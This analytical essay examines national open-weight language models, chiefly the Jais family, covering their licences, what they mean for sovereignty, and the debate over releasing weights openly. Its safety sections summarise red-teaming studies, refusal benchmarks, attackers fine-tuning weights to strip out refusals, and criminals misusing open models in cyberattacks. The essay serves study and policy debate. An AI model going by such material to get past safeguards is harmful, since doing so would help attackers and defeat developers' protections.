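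Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, so the emirate has backed two families of open models at once. The institute first offered Falcon 40B under a licence that required commercial users to pay 10 per cent of their revenue from the model above $1 million a year. Within days it dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0. It released the much larger Falcon 180B under its own licence again, which was free but listed forbidden uses and required companies to ask permission before selling shared access to the model. The licences for later versions, up to at least Falcon-H1 in 2025, also listed forbidden uses. The institute said it wanted to widen access and encourage collaboration, which explains why it released the weights but not why it changed the licences. The permission requirement looks like an attempt to keep the most profitable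 use of the model for itself.

Saudi Arabia has both open and closed models. The government's data and AI authority developed ALLaM to advance Arabic language technology, and HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, took it over in 2025. People can download a preview with 7 billion parameters, while HUMAIN offers the larger version, with 34 billion, through its own chat app.

HUMAIN commissioned its next large Arabic model, humain-m3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, as TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports. HUMAIN promised to publish the weights under the MiniMax Community License after further safety work, but it is not clear whether it has done so. If it does, users of a Saudi state company's model will have to follow a Chinese developer's license terms, much as users of Jais 70B may have to follow Meta's.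 Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. Having two foreign suppliers makes it harder for either to cut the kingdom off, though it does not provide the same kind of security as owning the model.

Qatar's Fanar has the same layered licence problem as Jais 70B. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, which presents Fanar as a sovereign project, released a chat model with 9 billion parameters under Apache 2.0. But it built that model on Google's Gemma 2, and Google requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on Google's restrictions with it.

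Apertus is the closest match to K2 Horizon. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They released the whole process so that others could inspect it, and they made legal compliance more central to their case for openness than any Gulf developer has. They left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the objection came after the text was collected, and aimed to meet the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act.

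Xing argued in MBZUAI's announcement of K2 Horizon that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API" (a developer's online service). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026) contrasted the release with the industry's trend towards secrecy. MBZUAI also wrote that K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership", so by then the national motive that reporters had inferred from the first Jais was part of the official case.

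### Does openness make a country more sovereign?

The Jais developers first argued in 2023 that open weights free users from depending on the supplier. A government that has downloaded Jais 3 could keep running it even if Abu Dhabi changed its policy or the two countries fell out.

Other countries gain most of this independence, however, because the United Arab Emirates could run Jais 3 even if it kept the weights secret. The argument for a closed national model is based on this point. The owner of a closed model can charge for each use, withdraw a faulty version and refuse a customer it distrusts. Once it publishes the weights, it can never again withdraw a version or refuse a customer, and foreign companies can sell access to the model without paying for its development.

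The loss of revenue is real but probably smaller than it sounds, because companies can still charge for hosting an open model. When K2 Horizon came out, MBZUAI listed Compass, the Core42 platform that also offers Siraj, as one of the places where customers could pay to use it, alongside Cerebras, Amazon's AWS and Europe's Nebius. Core42 has to compete with the other hosts for K2 Horizon's users, which limits what it can charge, whereas customers who want Siraj can't choose another host.

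A closed model also earns money only if people prefer it to the alternatives, and the national models have struggled to compete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96.4 per cent of the Arabic office tasks, the largest Jais 3 model completed 64.1 per cent, and Jais 2, the newest Jais when Siraj launched, completed none. This gap may be why Inception42 chose an American model for a product it wanted to sell. But that choice means Siraj isn't the closed national model that the argument describes. Inception42 controls the service, but American companies control the model and presumably receive some of the revenue.

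A stronger objection to the case for openness is that a government doesn't need an Emirati model to escape its suppliers. Alibaba's Qwen models are also free to download, and one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, completed 82.7 per cent of the Arabic office tasks. A ministry in Rabat could run it on its own machines as independently as it could run Jais 3. Jais 3's advantages over Qwen are closer attention to dialects and local culture, and a base model whose early training data anyone can search. The searchable data matters a good deal to a government that worries about what a foreign developer may have put into a model.

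The Jais 3 team itself relied on Chinese open models. Besides the office examples from MiniMax-M3, it used GLM-5 to translate English conversations into Arabic dialects and Qwen to rewrite web pages in different styles. In January 2026, MBZUAI called an earlier model, K2 Think V2, "fully sovereign". Jais 3 wouldn't meet a strict version of that standard, but it stopped depending on the Chinese models once training ended, so no Chinese company can switch it off. Siraj still depends on GPT-4.1, and OpenAI or Microsoft could end it by withdrawing that model.

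Dependence on foreign hardware is harder to avoid. The weights of the largest K2 Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, and running it requires a server with several advanced chips, which for most governments means American ones. Jais 2 ran entirely on Cerebras machines, according to Khaleej Times. The smallest K2 Horizon model takes up only 2.2 gigabytes and fits on a phone, but the Jais team didn't test its Arabic version on agent tasks. A government that wants to do without foreign suppliers altogether therefore has to accept a much weaker model, whatever its licence.

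## The safety dispute over open weights and how it applies to Jais

A government that runs Jais on its own machines takes on much of the work of keeping it safe, because the developers built some of their protections into the weights but kept others on their own servers.

### What comes with the download

In 2023 the Jais team gave the 13-billion-parameter chat model extra training on risky requests, which Sengupta, Sahu and colleagues describe in *Jais and Jais-chat*. The team started with Do-Not-Answer, a set of about 6,000 English questions that invite harmful answers, each paired with a harmless reply. They translated it into Arabic and added about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics. This training changed the weights, so downloaded copies of the chat model include its effects.

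The team put three further protections around its chat website. It added a safety prompt, a fixed set of instructions, to every conversation, telling the model to refuse illegal or dangerous requests. A keyword filter checked for obscene words, and two classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, checked for hateful and offensive language. If the filter or a classifier flagged a message, the website refused it without passing it to Jais.

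None of these guardrails is part of the weights. A developer can copy the safety prompt, which the paper prints in full, but has to build their own filters. The base model has even less protection because the team gave safety training only to the chat model.

Sengupta and colleagues wrote that the models were "not foolproof" and strongly urged adopters to run their own safety tests before deployment. This advice is sensible for a company that would lose customers if its assistant insulted them, but it does not address users who want harmful answers.

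### Safety training and tests for Jais 2

The Jais 2 team did much more safety training. It collected 205,125 examples from public datasets of offensive Arabic and had a language model explain why each was or wasn't offensive. Removing examples whose explanation contradicted the original label left 136,393 for training. The team also generated about 116,000 questions and safe answers, 50,000 on general risks and 66,000 on sensitive topics in the Arab world.

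To test the result, the team used about 5,800 Arabic questions from a benchmark that MBZUAI researchers published in 2024. *Jais 2* reports the share of answers that GPT-5 rated safe. GPT-5 graded answers on regional topics twice, once from a government's point of view and once from its opponents'.

| Model | Safety prompt | General risks (%) | Regional, government view (%) | Regional, opposition view (%) |
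|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | No | 80.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 |
| Jais 2 8B | Yes | 84.5 | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| Jais 2 70B | No | 82.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Jais 2 70B | Yes | 88.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 |

The safety prompt nearly eliminated the larger model's unsafe answers on regional topics, but it removed less than a third of those on general risks, which include malicious use. Without the prompt, about one answer in six was unsafe, and this rate is a better guide to what a downloader gets.

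These scores may overstate how safe Jais 2 is. The team based its categories of training questions on the benchmark's categories, so the model was trained on similar material. The team also changed one of the grading questions after checking a sample of answers by hand and finding many harmless ones marked unsafe. The original question was whether the model refused to answer, and the new one also accepted an unbiased reply. The change seems reasonable, and the team applied it to every model, but it made the regional part of the test easier to pass.

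Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model barely improved on its predecessor. It averaged 88.7 without the prompt across this benchmark and two others, compared with 88.4 for the Llama-based Jais 70B from 2024.

"Safety" in these tests also covers political caution. The team told the model that generated its training data to represent the country's legal and historical claims fairly in territorial disputes. When grading answers about these disputes from the government's point of view, the judge checked whether they confirmed "the country's narrative". A high regional score is therefore weak evidence of whether Jais would help a criminal.

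### Tests by other researchers

The most useful independent test is *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers downloaded the models from Hugging Face, so the website's filters did not affect the results. They put 8,270 harmful requests in standard Arabic to Jais 2 8B, and a separate safety model graded the answers. Averaged across the categories of harm, 26.1 per cent of Jais's answers were unsafe, compared with 10.3 per cent for Qatar's Fanar 1 and 4.5 per cent for Abu Dhabi's Falcon H1R.

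*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) also found that an older model, Jais 30B, gave safe answers only about a quarter of the time when testers directly asked for something harmful. This was the lowest rate among three Arab-developed models.

The same model did much better in a test of the full web service. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, which introduced the benchmark used for Jais 2, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) put their questions to Jais 30B through its official website, with the filters in place. It was the second safest of five models, after GPT-4o. The test wasn't independent, because the researchers were from MBZUAI and two of them had worked on Jais. The two studies of Jais 30B also used different questions and grading, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the filters alone. Still, a good result for the website doesn't show that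 the downloaded weights are safe.

### Jais 3, and the test that is missing

Jais 3 refuses far more harmful requests than Jais 2, according to its developers. They tested this with 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts from AraSafe, written by native speakers, and with English requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks.

| Model | Harmful Arabic requests refused (%) | Harmful English requests refused (%) |
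|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1 | 71.0 |
| Jais 3 7B | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 94.6 | 97.8 |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the largest Jais 3 model responded correctly 93.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Jais 2 70B. Jais 3 is still weaker in Arabic than in English, and the 375-billion-parameter model failed to refuse about 80 of the Arabic prompts.

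Further training can remove safeguards in the weights, and *Jais 3* notes that even harmless training can weaken them. The firm in Cairo should therefore retest its assistant after adapting it, even if the version it started from scored well.

A refusal test shows whether the original model complies with harmful requests. For open weights, it is at least as important to test how much the model could help a determined attacker once it no longer refuses. None of the technical reports on Jais 13B, Jais 2 and Jais 3 includes this second kind of test, and there is no sign that the developers published one before any release. The Jais 2 report, which includes safety results, came out in August 2026, eight months after the weights.

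### The case against open weights

OpenAI described two of the main objections to open weights in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied its own open models. It wrote that determined attackers could alter the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A company can correct a dangerous flaw in a closed model for every user on the day it discovers the flaw. MBZUAI could publish a corrected version of Jais 3, but it couldn't recall the old copies.

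The third objection is that nobody can monitor how people use downloaded weights. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts. It could not have done so if the criminal had run a downloaded model on a private computer.

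Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. They proposed other ways to get some of the benefits of open release, such as giving selected researchers access. Such access would have served the research aim of Jais but not the sovereignty aim. Open weights cannot give a ministry independence without giving it to criminals too.

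### The case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that they would let more people benefit from AI and keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. Meta also had a commercial interest in openness, since selling access to models wasn't its main business and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's models.

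Sengupta and colleagues on the Jais team also made the argument about scrutiny in 2023, writing that the lack of transparency in closed models created privacy and safety risks. The findings of Abdelnasser and colleagues support this argument, because they showed that a weakness in Jais 2 was larger than it appeared from its developers' own scores. Outsiders can also test closed models through an online service, as the ASAS testers did with Claude and GPT-4o. But with the weights, they can test the model without its filters, and the developer can't change their copy during the study.

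Scrutiny improves safety only if someone acts on the results. The Jais developers can fix problems in the next version, as they may have done with Jais 3, but they can't make anyone stop using Jais 2.

The argument about power applies to Jais in an unusual way, because its developers trained it to be cautious about governments. With a closed model, everyone has to accept the developer's idea of a safe answer about repression or a disputed border. A newspaper or human rights group can retrain Jais to discuss these subjects more frankly. The ability to change a model's safety training is therefore also a benefit of openness, at least where "safety" means political restraint.

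### Marginal risk and three Jais releases

Much of the dispute depends on what a release is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. In the case of fraud, a critic has to show that the release makes it cheaper, more effective or harder to stop, after allowing for defences such as spam filters. Showing that a model can write a fraudulent email isn't enough, because people can write one themselves or use another model.

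The marginal risk from Jais 13B was probably small. Meta had released Llama 2 the month before, and the chat versions of the two models performed almost identically in English, averaging 57.3 and 57.7 per cent on the Jais team's tests. Jais was better in Arabic, so the most plausible new harm was cheap Arabic spam or propaganda that no company could monitor. But closed models already wrote better Arabic, and a propagandist could have translated an English model's output.

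Jais 2 70B added little to what people could do in English. It scored 75.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 82.8 for Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B. It was also almost useless as an agent. In the Jais 3 team's tests, it completed 0.7 per cent of a set of command-line tasks and fixed 0.4 per cent of a set of real software faults, so an attacker could not have relied on it to break into a network by itself. It was more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B about the Arab world, which might help somebody write more convincing scams, although Qwen was slightly better on questions in dialect.

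The largest Jais 3 model is far more capable, completing 73.8 per cent of a set of command-line tasks and fixing 70.2 per cent of the software faults. But Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 86.1 and 80.8 per cent. K2 Horizon had also been public for six weeks, and the Arabic training hadn't made the largest model a better agent. Jais 3 mainly adds better Arabic, especially in dialects, where it matched or beat Qwen. That might help a fraudster who wants to sound Moroccan or Iraqi.

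The smaller Jais 3 models are a less obvious concern. On the command-line tasks, those with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters scored 7 to 16 points higher than the K2 Horizon versions. The 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 per cent, against 25.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, the best rival of its size that the team tested. An attacker with good hardware would choose a larger model, but these results mean that cheap computers can now do more. A review of the 375-billion-parameter model alone would not show this improvement.

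All of these estimates rest on tests of useful work, which are an imperfect guide to misuse. If each developer only has to show that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total risk can also grow a great deal without any single release looking reckless. Because MBZUAI published both K2 Horizon and Jais 3, it is fairer to compare the two releases together with the models that other developers had already made available than to treat Jais 3 as a small step beyond K2 Horizon. Given Qwen's lead, Jais 3 still looks like a modest addition, at least at the largest size.

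### What the leading developers do

OpenAI has come closest to measuring marginal risk directly. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The two models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters and are available under the Apache 2.0 license. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve.

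In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported that the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered model might have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. The study addressed the question that the Jais reports don't answer, though it was a developer's assessment of its own product, and an attacker in 2027 may have better methods. OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Jais 3 team used for comparison in autumn 2026.

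**Meta** used to advocate open release but now releases models selectively. A year after defending openness, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The Jais 3 team's tests include a 30-billion-parameter model called Muse-Glimmer among the open ones. If it belongs to the same family, as the name suggests, Meta now publishes some smaller models and keeps its best ones private. Zuckerberg cited safety, but a company that has spent heavily on a leading model also has a financial reason not to give it away.

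Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model and treats their theft as a danger. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, that make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic introduced them because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Publishing such a model's weights would defeat the purpose of the controls. Keeping the weights private also protects Anthropic's revenue and leaves outsiders dependent on whatever access the company allows.

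Chinese developers supply many of the strongest open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models and MiniMax-M3, but they keep some models closed, as Alibaba did in 2025 with Qwen3-Max, its largest Qwen3 model. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention that year, took a position close to that of the first Jais team. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, and as much better when combined with an external risk control system.

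Much like DeepSeek, the Jais developers have released models with safety training in the weights and a warning to add safeguards. They might have learned little from a study like OpenAI's on Jais 2, which was far from the frontier. Such a study would be worth doing for Jais 3 and K2 Horizon, because these models can carry out long technical tasks and the developers can't withdraw them.

### Evidence of misuse in 2026

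By late 2026 attackers were misusing open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

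The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This gives each side of the dispute some support. Open models are part of the problem, and their developers cannot cut off criminals by closing their accounts. But criminals can also get closed models through resold access, and an organisation that installs its updates and protects its passwords is safe from most of these attacks whichever model is used. Many organisations do neither, however, and cheaper attacks make more of them worth targeting.

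An attacker who wants a free model is unlikely to choose Jais 3 first while Qwen scores 12 points higher on command-line tasks. Jais 3's Arabic could be more useful for deceiving people, for instance in messages that persuade a clerk in Casablanca to hand over a password. None of the published Jais safety tests measures how well the models write deceptive messages.
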